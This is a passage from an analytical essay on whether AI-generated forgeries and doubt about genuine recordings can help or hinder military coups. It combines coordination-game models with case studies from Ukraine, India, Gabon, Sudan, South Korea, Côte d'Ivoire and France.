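To isolate this feedback, Tyson and Smith compare their regime with an equally strong one whose strength does not depend on what adherents decide. Public news always has a larger effect on the survival of their regime. The extra effect arises because adherents have to guess what other adherents believe. It disappears as λ approaches zero, when adherents no longer matter, and as adherents become extremely well informed relative to opponents, because they then have little need to guess.

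In the worked example, adding adherents raises the coup's chance of success after a forgery that everyone believes from 61 percent to about 70 percent. This version assumes that half of *E* counts towards the regime's strength, and it adjusts the regime's capacity so that the coup still has a 50 percent chance of success without a forgery. Both groups' readings are as noisy as before, and an adherent is indifferent when survival looks as likely as not.

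Public news can influence a regime's insiders even when they already know the regime well. Tyson and Smith find that both groups adjust the threshold at which they act by the same amount in response to public news, however good their private information is. Well-informed adherents learn little about the regime from the news, but they learn how less-informed people are likely to behave and have to take that into account. A security chief who knew that a recording was forged might similarly have to consider how people who believed it would behave, although Tyson and Smith do not model forgeries and assume that everyone trusts the public signal equally.

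If this is right, a leader cannot keep commanders loyal just by reassuring them in private. The commanders also need to know that the regime's opponents have heard the reassurance. Tyson and Smith derive these results mathematically and do not test them on coups.

### The Zaluzhnyi videos

An announcement of the kind these models describe appeared in a Telegram video on the evening of 7 November 2023. In it, a synthetic version of General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, called President Volodymyr Zelensky an enemy of the state and told soldiers to disobey criminal orders and enter Kyiv with their weapons.

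The forgers had real tension to exploit, as a chronology by the Ukrainian media watchdog Detector Media shows. On 30 October unnamed officials in the president's office told *Time* that Zelensky believed blindly in victory even though the counteroffensive had failed. Zaluzhnyi then wrote in *The Economist* that the war had reached a deadlock, and Zelensky publicly disagreed. On 6 November an explosive device hidden in a birthday present killed the general's aide, Major Hennadii Chastiakov. The next evening a legislator, Volodymyr Ariev, wrote on Facebook that the defence minister had asked Zelensky to dismiss Zaluzhnyi, then deleted the post 20 minutes later and called it a mistake. The first video appeared that evening, at 8:33 according to Kyiv Post. In it, the false Zaluzhnyi accused Zelensky of killing the aide and planning to kill the general next.

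Another video followed at 2:16 in the morning, in which the fake general said that the media had, as expected, called the first appeal a deepfake and Russian propaganda. According to the fact-checking site Myth Detector, he claimed this was because Zelensky owned all of Ukraine's media. On 10 November, a synthetic Zelensky announced that Zaluzhnyi was dead and so could not deny the videos. Two or three days later, another fake Zaluzhnyi told soldiers to leave the trenches and overthrow the government.

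These sequels tried to explain away the denials, and the idea behind them has some logic. A government would have good reason to dismiss a genuine call to mutiny as fake, so its denial alone proves little. A denial from Zaluzhnyi in person would be much harder to discount, which is presumably why the forgers declared him dead. That claim could hold up only until he next appeared in public.

Ukrainian officials responded quickly. On 8 November the government's Center for Countering Disinformation declared the video a deepfake and said Zaluzhnyi had not called for a coup. It traced the first video to a Telegram channel called Radio Trukha and, according to the fact-checkers at StopFake, said that on 7 November it had predicted such operations. Andrii Yusov, a representative of military intelligence, responded with a joke. In RBC-Ukraine's *Deepfakes with Ukraine's army chief* (2023), he mentioned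 another deepfake, in which Zaluzhnyi disagrees with Zelensky over which occupied city to hit with a missile, and added, "I prefer this version." A public joke like this can do more than a dry correction because it shows each listener that others are not taking the video seriously either.

No report has emerged of any soldier or unit defecting because of the videos. Poor quality does not obviously explain this, because StopFake noticed flashing light and unnatural eyelids, but Myth Detector found the lip movements and expressions very natural. In DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine*, a review of the war up to April 2024, Roman Osadchuk concluded that manipulated videos of this sort had "yet to fool a broad audience".

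The rift was deeper than outsiders knew. In an Associated Press interview published in The Independent's *Zelensky’s ‘rival’ reveals deep rift between them after army ousting and raid*, Zaluzhnyi said that security service agents tried to search his office in September 2022, and that he warned Zelensky's chief of staff that military reinforcements were already on their way to central Kyiv. The security service denies that any search took place, and AP could not confirm the account. When Zelensky did dismiss him in February 2024, Zaluzhnyi left the post and later went to London as ambassador. RBC-Ukraine reported another fake call for a march on Kyiv amid news of his resignation, but the call had no visible effect.

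So a real quarrel among the leadership and a series of forged appeals did not produce a coup, which is good evidence that a forgery can't start one from nothing. It is much weaker evidence about a coup already under way. The army was fighting an invader, nobody was marching on Kyiv, and an officer must have thought the chance of others joining was close to zero, so only very strong news could have changed the officer's choice.

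### Cheap and costly signals

A more general objection is that officers have little reason to take a forged video seriously. Plotters try to seize the broadcasting station early, which is hard to do without armed people who can get past the guards and hold the building. Holding the station is evidence of strength because weaker plotters would find it difficult or expensive to do, whereas anyone can release a forged video, whatever the truth. Suppose strong plotters take the station in 80 percent of attempts and weak ones in 20 percent. An officer who sees that plotters hold it should multiply the odds that they are strong by four. If strong and weak plotters are equally likely to release a forged video, an officer who knows it is forged should leave those odds unchanged.

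Laboratory experiments partly support this objection. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate conveys no information when the person making it would want the other player to cooperate in any case. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this in a version of the stag hunt, a game in which players do best if both join, but a player who joins alone does badly. Contrary to Aumann's argument, messages did help the players coordinate. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) also found that messages could move players towards the better outcome, but that agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred the other side to make a particular choice. Plotters have that kind of preference. Unlike plotters, however, the players did not risk a court martial if they misjudged each other.

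A forgery may escape this problem by seeming to come from someone else, but how well that works depends on how common forgeries are. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain commander has defected, and suppose a recording of the announcement would appear in 80 percent of real defections. If a forgery would appear in only 1 percent of cases where the commander stayed loyal, the recording should raise the officer's estimate to about 90 percent. If one would appear in 10 percent of such cases, the estimate should rise to 47 percent, and if in half of them, to only 15 percent. By this reckoning, a forged defection is most dangerous in a country that has not seen one before, whereas Ukrainian officers had seen several within a week.

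### Forged evidence of force

Defenders of the case can reply that a forgery could show the costly signal itself, such as a unit that has changed sides, rather than a general talking. Forgers have tried this in Ukraine. One video purported to show members of the 117th Territorial Defense Brigade asking Zaluzhnyi to remove the government, but DFRLab reports that the real brigade said these people had never belonged to it. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreading fake videos featuring alleged Ukrainian soldier* describes a similar case in which a supposed member of the 114th Brigade urged troops to march on Kyiv. The Center for Countering Disinformation contacted the brigade and learned that it had no such soldier.

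A forgery from India went further. In July 2026, during protests over a leaked exam paper, fake videos of army personnel making political statements began to circulate, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Target Indian Army Amid Protests* (2026). In one, the country's most senior officer, General N.S. Raja Subramani, appeared to announce that more than 30,000 soldiers had resigned because police had beaten their children at a protest in Delhi. Under the theory, this is close to the most damaging message possible, because it reports mass defection and seems to come from someone with no motive to invent it. The government's fact-checkers declared the video fake and attributed its spread to Pakistani propaganda accounts, according to IANS's *Jantar Mantar protests* (2026). As in Ukraine, there is no sign that any unit acted on it.

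These forgeries looked like defections but did not have a defection's other effects. A brigade that has really changed sides stops obeying its headquarters, and other people can see it and its vehicles. A forged video also leaves the president free to go on air. Genuine signals of discontent appeared in Ukraine in July 2026, after Zelensky ousted Mykhailo Fedorov, whom some saw as a possible rival. PBS reported that the air force's deputy commander resigned and that soldiers on leave joined the protests. Colleagues could check that the deputy commander had really given up the post.

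Hacking a broadcaster falls between the two. In March 2022, pro-Russian hackers put a deepfake of Zelensky on a Ukrainian news site. In it he appeared to resign and tell the army to surrender, and the hackers ran the same message in a television channel's on-screen text. The hack took more skill than posting a video, but it did not show that anyone controlled troops in Kyiv. The deepfake was also so poor that even pro-Kremlin channels called it fake.

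DFRLab describes one forgery that deceived its targets. Members of Ukraine's International Legion joined a video call with a fake version of former president Petro Poroshenko, who drew them into agreeing with inflammatory remarks about Zelensky. But the call was private, so it lacked the publicity that gives a broadcast extra force. Journalists and officials exposed the public forgeries, which could have had that force. A message to a few people could still matter if they commanded the decisive units, but it would have to work by deceiving them rather than by changing what they expected everyone else to do.

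The reply is strongest once a coup has begun and some units really have defected. Another defection is then plausible, many officers may be close to their thresholds, and a headquarters that doesn't answer the telephone might have changed sides or might just be busy. None of the Ukrainian or Indian forgeries appeared in such conditions, so their failure is weak evidence about what a forgery would do during a real coup attempt.

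## The case that doubt about genuine evidence matters more

Once officers know that anyone can fabricate a general's voice, they have a reason to hesitate over genuine orders, warnings from colleagues and videos of a president claiming to be still in charge, even if nobody has forged anything. A forgery, by contrast, has to be convincing and appear at the right moment, and there are no reports that the forgeries in Ukraine and India led any unit to move.

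*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a study of evidence before the International Criminal Court, treats the rejection of genuine recordings as a deeper problem than deception by fake ones. A commander filmed giving an unlawful order can claim that the audio was cloned. A court has months or years to call experts and settle the question, but a garrison deciding whether to obey may have an hour.

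In the two-officer game, doubt about what the other believes is enough to stop both officers, even if both judge the evidence correctly.

### Messages that may not be trusted

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a puzzle called the electronic mail game, which can be adapted to the two officers. A and B command units that could together stop an unlawful takeover. If a takeover is under way and both resist, each gains *b*. An officer who resists alone, or who moves troops over a false alarm, loses *k*. An officer who stays put gets zero.

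Only A can see whether a takeover has begun. If it has, A's phone automatically sends B a warning. If the warning arrives, B's phone automatically confirms it, A's phone confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a small chance ε of being lost, and each officer knows only how many messages their own phone has sent.

Suppose that *b* = *k*, so an officer resists only if success looks more likely than not. Suppose also that ε is 1 percent and that the initial probability of a takeover was at most 50 percent. If B has heard nothing, there is almost certainly no takeover, and B does not resist.

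Now suppose A's phone has sent the warning and received no confirmation. Either the warning went astray, which had a chance of ε, or it arrived and the confirmation went astray, which had a chance of (1 − ε)ε. The chance that B received the warning is therefore

(1 − ε)ε / [ε + (1 − ε)ε] = (1 − ε)/(2 − ε),

or 49.7 percent. Since B does nothing without a warning, A's chance of success is just under one half, and A stays put as well.

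When B has received the warning, confirmed it and heard nothing more, B knows the takeover is real. But B's confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than A's reply to it. If the confirmation was lost, A is in the position just described and will not move. B therefore does not move either. The same reasoning applies to A after two messages, to B after two, and so on. On average the phones send about a hundred messages before one is lost, and both officers still do nothing. If they had learned of the takeover together in the same room, both resisting would have been a stable outcome.

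For this argument, a message that its recipient takes for a fake is the same as one that never arrives. If B hears A's voice but suspects it is cloned, A is no better off than if the line had been cut. Confirmations do not solve the problem, because a forger could have produced those too.

The result also holds without the odd arrangement of automatic phones. *Faulty Communication* finds that it holds with more realistic timing, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. Officers often communicate this way, in separate messes, headquarters and group chats.

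It does depend on the payoffs. If the gain is twice the loss, the threshold is one third, and A will resist after a single unconfirmed warning as long as A expects B to act on it. It also depends on both officers following the reasoning to the end and being sure that the other does too. If A thinks B would probably act after ten confirmations, A can act as well, and the chain of reasoning breaks. Real officers surely don't reason through a hundred layers. Morris, in *Coordination, Communication and Common Knowledge*, concedes that such puzzles can seem distant from practical concerns, but argues that they help explain how people coordinate under uncertainty. That seems right for the first few layers, where an officer wonders whether a colleague got the message and believed it.

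Doubt about a public video has a milder effect. Suppose both officers see the same genuine video, and both know that one officer in ten will take such a video for a fake. If their doubts are independent, an officer who believes the video puts the chance that the other does too at 90 percent. That is enough for joint action even when the loss is four times the gain, which sets the threshold at 80 percent. If one officer in four would dismiss the video, the chance falls to 75 percent, below the threshold, so neither acts even though each probably believes the video. When evidence is public, then, doubt has to be fairly common before it stops cautious people from acting.

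### Noise and reputation

In the regime-change model, doubt can affect either the elites' private readings or the public signals they share.

If commanders trust calls and messages from their colleagues less, their private readings become noisier, so σ rises and the shared belief *z* counts for more. Its weight in an elite's best estimate is a fifth when σ is 0.5 and four fifths when σ is 2. With *b* = *k*, the equation for the critical strength reduces to

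*q*(θ\*) = σ(θ\* − *z*).

With almost perfect readings, θ\* is 0.50 whatever the elites believed beforehand. Noise moves it far from 0.50, in a direction that depends on the regime's reputation.

| Private noise σ | Weight on the shared belief | θ\* if elites think the regime strong (*z* = 1) | θ\* if they think it weak (*z* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Near 0** | Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **0.5** | 20% | 0.38 | 0.62 |
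| **1** | 50% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| **2** | 80% | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose a regime has a reputation for strength (*z* = 1) but a true strength of only 0.35. When σ is 0.5, 40 percent of elites join the coup and the regime falls. If distrust doubles the noise, only 18 percent join and it survives. Now suppose the regime has a reputation for weakness (*z* = 0) but a true strength of 0.65. The same rise in noise increases the share joining from 60 to 82 percent, and the regime falls when it would otherwise have survived.

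So distrust protects a regime that people overrate, but helps plotters against one that people underrate. A general collapse of trust in recordings may help a president whom everyone has long assumed to be secure, and hurt a junta that took power last year and looks shaky.

The average effect is modest. If regimes vary in strength as the prior assumes, a coup against a government that elites think is strong succeeds 31 percent of the time when private readings are almost perfect and 22 percent of the time when σ is 1. Against a government they think is weak, the figures are 69 and 78 percent. That change in σ is a very large loss of information, and it is hard to see deepfakes causing all of it by themselves, because commanders who share a building can learn one another's mood without recordings.

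Doubt about public evidence can have a larger effect. In the earlier example of a regime of strength 0.65, suppose a false rumour that the president is dead has lowered the shared mean from 0.5 to zero. The president then releases a genuine video. If everyone believes it, the mean returns to 0.5 and the regime survives. If everyone dismisses it, the regime falls, as it did after the forged announcement, because elites are left with the same beliefs that a successful lie would have given them. The regime survives only if elites credit the video with a little over half of its face value.

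The example also shows a limit to the argument that doubt matters more. Dismissing a video leaves beliefs unchanged, so it can bring down a government only if a rumour, a leader's absence or a forgery has already shaken confidence in that government. In a calm capital, officers who disbelieve everything they see will still assume the president is in charge.

### How often people reject what is real

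People have probably been giving less weight to genuine video. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed each of 973 American adults 18 short clips of everyday scenes. Half were real, and the rest came from the video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5 percent of the clips correctly. Earlier studies found that people tend to judge clips to be human-made, but these participants had almost no bias either way, which implies that they mistook more than a third of the real clips for AI.

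If officers were that sceptical, one who believed a real video would put the chance of a given colleague believing it at less than two thirds. That is enough for an officer whose potential gain and loss are equal, but well short of the 80 percent that a more cautious officer needs. The comparison almost certainly overstates the problem, because the participants knew that their task was to spot AI and a silent clip of someone cooking gives a viewer little to check. A president's video gives viewers more to check because it has a voice and a setting, and some of them know the president.

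The liar's dividend experiments of Schiff and colleagues tested what happens when a politician in trouble tells people that a particular story or clip is fake, which nobody did in the experiment just described. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they gave each participant one of four real stories, each about a former American politician (two Democrats and two Republicans) who had made an embarrassing or insensitive remark. Some participants then read a statement from the politician, written by the researchers, calling the story false, while others read no response. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can know what is true any more ("informational uncertainty"), and the other blamed political opponents ("oppositional rallying"). Two of the five experiments showed some participants the remark on video instead of in writing.

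Both kinds of false claim worked against written stories. Across four pooled experiments, support for the politician rose by 0.17 standard deviations after the appeal to uncertainty and by 0.21 after the attack on opponents. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less opposed to the politician. In another experiment, however, a fact-check cancelled the gain in support.

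The claims mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when politicians blamed their opponents in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues could not establish why that result differed from the one in early 2021. The 2022 test came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling ran high, but the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had also dropped from 22 to 8 percent. If familiarity with deepfakes is the reason, video may now offer less protection against such claims than it did in 2021. Both experiments also predate today's video generators.

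It is less clear that the claims worked by changing what people believed. In the fifth experiment, which used the clearest question, 44 percent of those who saw no response believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who read a denial. The other experiments that measured belief found no significant drop, even where support rose. A claim of fakery may therefore give people an excuse as well as a reason for doubt. Officers who would rather wait could later tell whichever side wins that they thought the evidence was fake, though no one has tested whether they would.

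How credible a genuine recording is also depends on what other genuine recordings look like. Many cameras and publishers can now attach a cryptographic signature that shows where a recording came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the probability that a recording is genuine if it has no signature but has passed an automated detector:

(1 − π)(1 − *c*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − π)(1 − *c*)(1 − *f*) + π(1 − *s*)].

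Here π is the share of recordings that are fabricated, *c* is the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature, *f* is the share of genuine recordings the detector wrongly flags, and *s* is the share of fabrications it catches. Suppose one recording in ten is fabricated, and the detector catches half of the fabrications and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. If no one signs recordings, an unsigned one that passes the detector is 94 percent likely to be genuine. If 90 percent of genuine recordings carry a signature, that figure drops to 63 percent, because a missing signature is now suspicious. A president in hiding who records a message on a borrowed phone could easily end up with an unsigned video when people expect more fabrications than usual.

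### Proofs of life in Gabon and Sudan

Writers on deepfakes often cite Gabon as a case where doubt about a genuine video led to a coup attempt. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in 2018 and disappeared from public view. Officials issued vague and sometimes conflicting statements about his health, and some Gabonese began to suspect that he was dead. On 31 December the government released a video of him giving the traditional New Year address. His right arm was oddly still and he mumbled parts of the speech, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Welcome to the age of uncertainty* (2019). Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reports that Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against Bongo in the previous two elections, argued that the video was a deepfake. A week after its release, soldiers attempted the country's first coup since 1964, but failed.

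The video seems to have been real. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* reports that forensic analysts never found anything altered in it, and MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes the president's appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

The suspicion of forgery may not have caused the coup attempt. Schiff and colleagues write that the deepfake allegation "helped to spur" it, but the soldiers said that the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to govern. A genuine video of a president who looks very ill can raise the same doubts, so the soldiers could have made this complaint without suspecting a forgery. Gabon is good evidence that a proof of life can fail to reassure people, but weak evidence that suspicion of a deepfake caused the coup attempt.

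The government's secrecy probably did more damage than the technology. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* recounts that the authorities censored local news sites that questioned the president's health. One of them, Gabon Review, had asked in January 2019 whether the video was a deepfake. In September 2019 the authorities threatened Bloomberg with legal action for reporting that Bongo was in hospital in Britain. The doubt lasted because there were so few independent reports to check a video against. Nearly a year after the address, Julie Owono told Politico that some people even wondered whether someone was impersonating the president. But suspicion that the president was unfit, or even dead, did not persuade enough soldiers that the rest of the army was about to move.

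Sudan had a longer dispute over whether a leader was alive. War broke out in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Supporters of the army soon spread the rumour that Hemedti was dead and that every sign of life was fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) describes theories involving a twin, a humanoid robot and AI-generated footage. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing the rumour. Only 52.6 percent believed the video was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure.

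That is a lot of doubt about a man who was alive, but Mohamed argues that it reflected people's wishes more than their judgement of the footage. Some thought Hemedti deserved to die, and others hoped that his death would end the war. Doubt could have broken up the RSF only if his own commanders shared it, and they had less reason to wish him dead and better ways to find out whether he was. The RSF went on fighting. This kind of doubt could prolong a war by persuading one side that the other has lost its leader, but it is less likely to make that leader's own officers desert.

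False claims of fakery can also fail. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of his conversation with other politicians was AI-generated, but it was authentic. Of 105 popular comments on Ardol's statement, Mohamed found that 91.4 percent expressed distrust of it and 1.9 percent accepted it. Popular comments are not a random sample of opinion, and many of the commenters already disliked Ardol. But some pointed out that the recording had three people talking over one another and a navigation device in the background, which they thought AI could not yet imitate. That argument was sensible in 2023, but it gets weaker as audio models improve.

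### Seoul, 3 December 2024

South Korea provides the best-documented case of a senior politician mistaking the real announcement of a power grab for a fake. At 10:23 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a surprise television address. Lee Jae-myung, the leader of the main opposition party, was in bed when his wife showed him the video. Lee told CNN that he replied, "That's a deepfake. It has to be a deepfake," and that he still thought it was fabricated as he watched Yoon speak (Watson, Wright and colleagues, *South Korean opposition leader thought martial law announcement was ‘a deepfake’*).

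Rhee Chang-yong, the governor of the central bank, also thought that the video was a deepfake, and he believed hackers had broken into the television station, according to The Korea Times' *BOK chief says martial law fiasco will not dent economy* (2024). Both men's doubts were reasonable, because no president had declared martial law for 44 years and Yoon had kept the plan from many of his own senior officials. Plotters need secrecy, and a well-kept secret makes their genuine announcement look more like a forgery.

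Lee's doubt lasted less than 17 minutes. He did not see the video the moment it aired, and by 10:40, 17 minutes after the address began, he was urging all lawmakers to gather at the National Assembly, according to the timeline in *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024).

Those minutes are very unlikely to have delayed the vote. Under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly can require the president to lift martial law. More than 150 lawmakers, enough for a quorum, had arrived by about midnight, but the session did not open until 12:48 a.m., and the motion passed 190 to 0 at 1:04. Lawmakers were slowed by the difficulty of getting in. The compound's gates closed at 10:57, and police then blocked the main entrances, so some lawmakers had to climb the walls, as Reuters' *South Korea’s short-lived martial law* shows. Many who arrived after the police and soldiers struggled to reach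 the chamber. One lawmaker, Kim Min-seok, said he missed the vote by a second, but Financial News reports that he had been asleep and then found the chamber's doors locked.

Lee's next step was well suited to overcoming other people's doubts. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) describes how he livestreamed his journey for nearly 23 minutes, calling on citizens to come to the Assembly and warning that the military might arrest lawmakers. Near the end, he climbed over a fence into the grounds. The Asia Business Daily's *From Martial Law Declaration to Approval of Martial Law Lift Request* puts the audience at 2.38 million. Viewers could see that Lee was taking a real risk and, from the comments, that others were watching too. Yuting Alina He's *How livestreaming helped save South Korean democracy* credits the stream with mobilising the public. Some viewers wrote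 that they were answering the call, but people were also watching the news on television, and nobody can say how many would have come without the stream.

Other evidence also arrived quickly. Journalists and bystanders filmed the helicopters and troops at the Assembly from many angles. Lawmakers who had been exchanging messages in group chats gathered in one chamber, where each could see how many others had come. Meeting in person replaced the chain of confirmations in Rubinstein's game, but officers scattered across several garrisons usually cannot meet this way.

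Lawmakers had less time to spare than the outcome suggests. Lee's call went out 17 minutes before the gates closed. If he had taken another 15 minutes to be convinced, many lawmakers would have set out only as police were sealing the compound. Enough of them might still have climbed in, because they had about 40 more votes than they needed, but soldiers were inside the building by 12:38, ten minutes before the session began.

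## The case that forgeries change little

Lee Jae-myung was wrong about the martial-law address for less than 17 minutes. Sceptics would expect someone with so much at stake to correct such a mistake quickly. The people who decide a coup mostly know one another, can phone one another, and risk prison or death if they misjudge the outcome. They can check a recording better than the public can, and they have a stronger reason to do so. An officer who believes a forgery still has to consider who commands the troops nearest the palace.

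### Why an officer would telephone first

The payoffs from the two-officer game give a rough idea of the value of checking a recording by telephone. Suppose an officer hears a recording of a senior commander joining a coup and thinks it is 80 percent likely to be genuine. The coup has a 90 percent chance of success if the recording is genuine and a 10 percent chance if it is forged, or 74 percent overall. With *b* = *k* = 10, joining at once is worth 4.8 on average. An officer who first telephones, learns the truth and joins only if the recording is genuine can expect 6.4, so the call is worth 1.6. Checking becomes more valuable as the punishment for joining a failed coup grows. If that loss doubles to 20, the call is worth 3.4.

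In these figures, the call has no downside. But if the winners purge their opponents, as Capozza argues, an officer who spends an hour checking may join a successful coup too late to be safe. When *k* is 10, the call stops being worthwhile once the loss from arriving late exceeds about 2.2, which is less than a quarter of the gain from joining a successful coup. When *k* is 20, the limit is about 4.7. Officers therefore have more reason to check if they mainly fear the government, and more reason to rush if they mainly fear the plotters. The sceptics have fear of the government in mind, and they are probably right about most countries most of the time, because few officers expect a coup to win.

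The call also has to settle the question, which it does easily if the commander in the recording answers and denies everything. But a commander who really has changed sides may not admit it to a caller who could be loyal, and the caller may look disloyal just for asking.

Sceptics can also point out that genuine appeals often fail, and that a forged appeal is unlikely to do better than a genuine one with the same content. Juan Guaidó appealed to Venezuela's army in 2019, and Maduro stayed in power. Singh still thinks messages can have an effect, and told GZERO Media that information and expectations matter most, but officers who ignore an opposition leader's own appeal have no obvious reason to obey a forged version of it.

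### A coup needs plotters who are ready

Capozza writes that "coups are launched, not drawn," meaning that they do not strike regimes at random. In Capozza's model, a small core of plotters acts as soon as its chance of success justifies the risk of hanging. In the notation of the two-officer game, this happens when that chance reaches *k*/(*b* + *k*), where *b* and *k* are now the plotters' gain and loss.

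If the plotters' chances improve gradually and they act as soon as the threshold is reached, every coup starts with a chance of success close to the threshold. The share of coups that succeed then depends on what plotters stand to gain and lose, not on the strength of the regimes they attack. Capozza uses this to explain why about half of all attempts succeed, and why that share has barely changed even though attempts have become much rarer. It also explains why the actors with the least firepower succeed most often. Presumably they have the most to fear from a fight and so wait for better odds.

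Sceptics point out that a coup needs somebody ready to launch it. A false report of a coup can reach millions and still have no effect if there are no plotters to take advantage of it. A large audience does not make up for the lack of plotters, since in Capozza's words "a mass mob is not a small coup". A forgery has to influence the few people with arms, command and proximity, who are also best placed to check it.

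The model is less reassuring if plotters can plan on using a forgery. Suppose they need a 50 percent chance of success and expect a forgery to add 11 percentage points, the average gain from the fully believed forgery in the worked example. They can then launch when their chance without it is only 39 percent. Half of all attempts still succeed, but attempts come sooner, and some happen that otherwise never would. A steady success rate would therefore not show that forgeries are harmless. Their effect would appear in the number of attempts, which also depends on many other things. Plotters would take this gamble only if they were fairly confident that officers would believe the forgery, and nothing in the record so far would give them that confidence.

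Physical control matters too. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* uses data on what happened to leaders during coups between 1950 and 2017, and finds that coups are significantly more likely to succeed when the plotters capture the leader. It also suggests that capture is less likely where the regime has created a separate presidential guard as a counterweight. A forgery cannot capture a leader, which supports the sceptics. But a captured president cannot telephone commanders or appear on television, so the finding also fits Singh's account of coups as coordination games. Baker and colleagues use coup data to try to estimate separately the rewards of a coup, the regime's strength and the quality of information. A forgery would directly affect only what elites believe.

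A government can also make a harmless hoax dangerous by overreacting. Capozza concludes that indiscriminate terror topples regimes while selective terror protects them. When anyone could be the next victim, loyalty offers no safety, so even officers with no quarrel with the government have a reason to join its enemies. A president who responded to forged evidence of a mutiny by arresting every officer named in it could create the discontent that the forgers had invented.

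### Côte d'Ivoire, May 2025

On 19 May 2025 Harouna Sawadogo, an activist in Burkina Faso with 200,000 TikTok followers, posted a video urging soldiers in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire to stage a coup. An hour later he posted another, claiming that a coup was under way and showing gunfire from recent fighting between India and Pakistan. The BBC's *Why 'pan-Africanist' influencers pushed rumours of a coup* (2025) found no earlier popular post about the supposed coup. The next day accounts in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa picked up the story in English. Soon people were writing that soldiers had captured or killed President Alassane Ouattara, that the army chief, Lassina Doumbia, was dead, and that the internet was down.

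Most of the supposed evidence of a coup in Côte d'Ivoire was real footage of other events. Asante (2025), in *Côte d’Ivoire coup disinformation*, checked six viral videos and found all of them out of context. One showed soldiers mistreating Ouattara's predecessor, Laurent Gbagbo, during his arrest in April 2011. Others showed a shopping centre fire in February, soldiers celebrating on motorbikes in Burkina Faso, and a busy military base in Guinea. According to The Journal, footage of a marching crowd came from protests in Nairobi in 2024.

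AI did play a part in the rumour. The BBC found AI-generated reports among the videos that drew millions of views on YouTube, and DUBAWA's *Ivory Coast on fire* (2025) found AI-generated images on X. The rumour also drew on a real event. On 19 May, gunfire outside a headquarters in Abidjan's Plateau district injured several people. The shooting had nothing to do with a coup, but one account used a clip with loud gunshots as evidence of one.

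People in Abidjan had little trouble finding out that there had been no coup. DUBAWA's *False no military coup has taken place in Ivory Coast* (2025) quotes a local journalist, Air Jeannin, who said on the afternoon of 21 May that she had been at the presidential palace a minute earlier and "didn't see any tanks". Ouattara chaired a meeting of the council of ministers that day, and the presidency released pictures. In TheCable's *Côte d’Ivoire’s Ouattara attends council of ministers meeting despite coup rumours*, another journalist, Christelle Kouamé, rebutted the claim of an internet blackout by pointing out that she was using the internet to talk to the reporter.

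The national cybersecurity agency officially denied the coup on 22 May, three days after Sawadogo's posts, and Ouattara attended a UNESCO prize ceremony in Abidjan the same day. Although three days is a long time in a coup, there are no reports that any officer, minister or unit changed sides while the rumour spread. This suggests that Ivorian elites knew the government was still in power without an official denial.

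It is less clear that the rumour ever tested those elites. DUBAWA noticed that the posts were mostly in English and used the name "Ivory Coast", although the country's official language is French and its official name is Côte d'Ivoire, so many of the people who made the rumour viral were addressing foreigners. Sawadogo did call on Ivorian soldiers in French, but nobody has established how many of them saw or believed his video.

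A fair count of coup rumours includes those that preceded a real coup as well as those that came to nothing. The BBC cites an assessment by the US Defense Department's Africa Center that networks linked to Russia's Wagner Group tried to spark coup rumours in Niger in 2023. Soldiers overthrew Niger's president that July. This doesn't show that the rumours helped, and the soldiers had their own reasons, but it makes the record less one-sided than the Ivorian case suggests.

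### France, December 2025

A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso made the video of the false coup in France entirely with AI tools. In it, invented television journalists reported that an unidentified colonel had seized power. He posted it on TikTok on 9 December and on Facebook soon afterwards. Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025) reports more than 12 million views, and some of the headlines collected by the OECD give figures as high as 20 million. He had learned to make such videos from YouTube and had started his business only that October, according to Seneweb (2025).

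According to heise online's *Fake news about coup*, the teenager who posted the video wanted to advertise his training courses and had no political aim. French officials asked Facebook to take it down, but the company replied that the video did not break its rules. Macron then tried in person and also failed. The teenager removed the video about a week after first posting it, when *Le Monde* contacted him.

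Unsurprisingly, no French officer is known to have acted on the fake coup report, but an African head of state, whom Macron did not name, sent him a Facebook message about it. Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'* translates the message as "My dear president. What's happening in your country? I'm very worried."

Both sides can cite this incident. The president presumably had diplomats to consult but still took seriously a video that a teenager had made to sell lessons, so high office evidently does not protect people from being fooled. But the president then did what the sceptics say elites do, and asked the person most likely to know. Sending a worried message carries little risk and commits the sender to nothing, whereas an officer who moves a battalion has committed a crime if the news is false, and could be executed. Someone can believe a report enough to ask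 about it without believing it enough to take that risk.

The report was easy to check only because it was false. If a colonel had really taken the Élysée, a reassuring reply from Macron's Facebook account would have proved very little.

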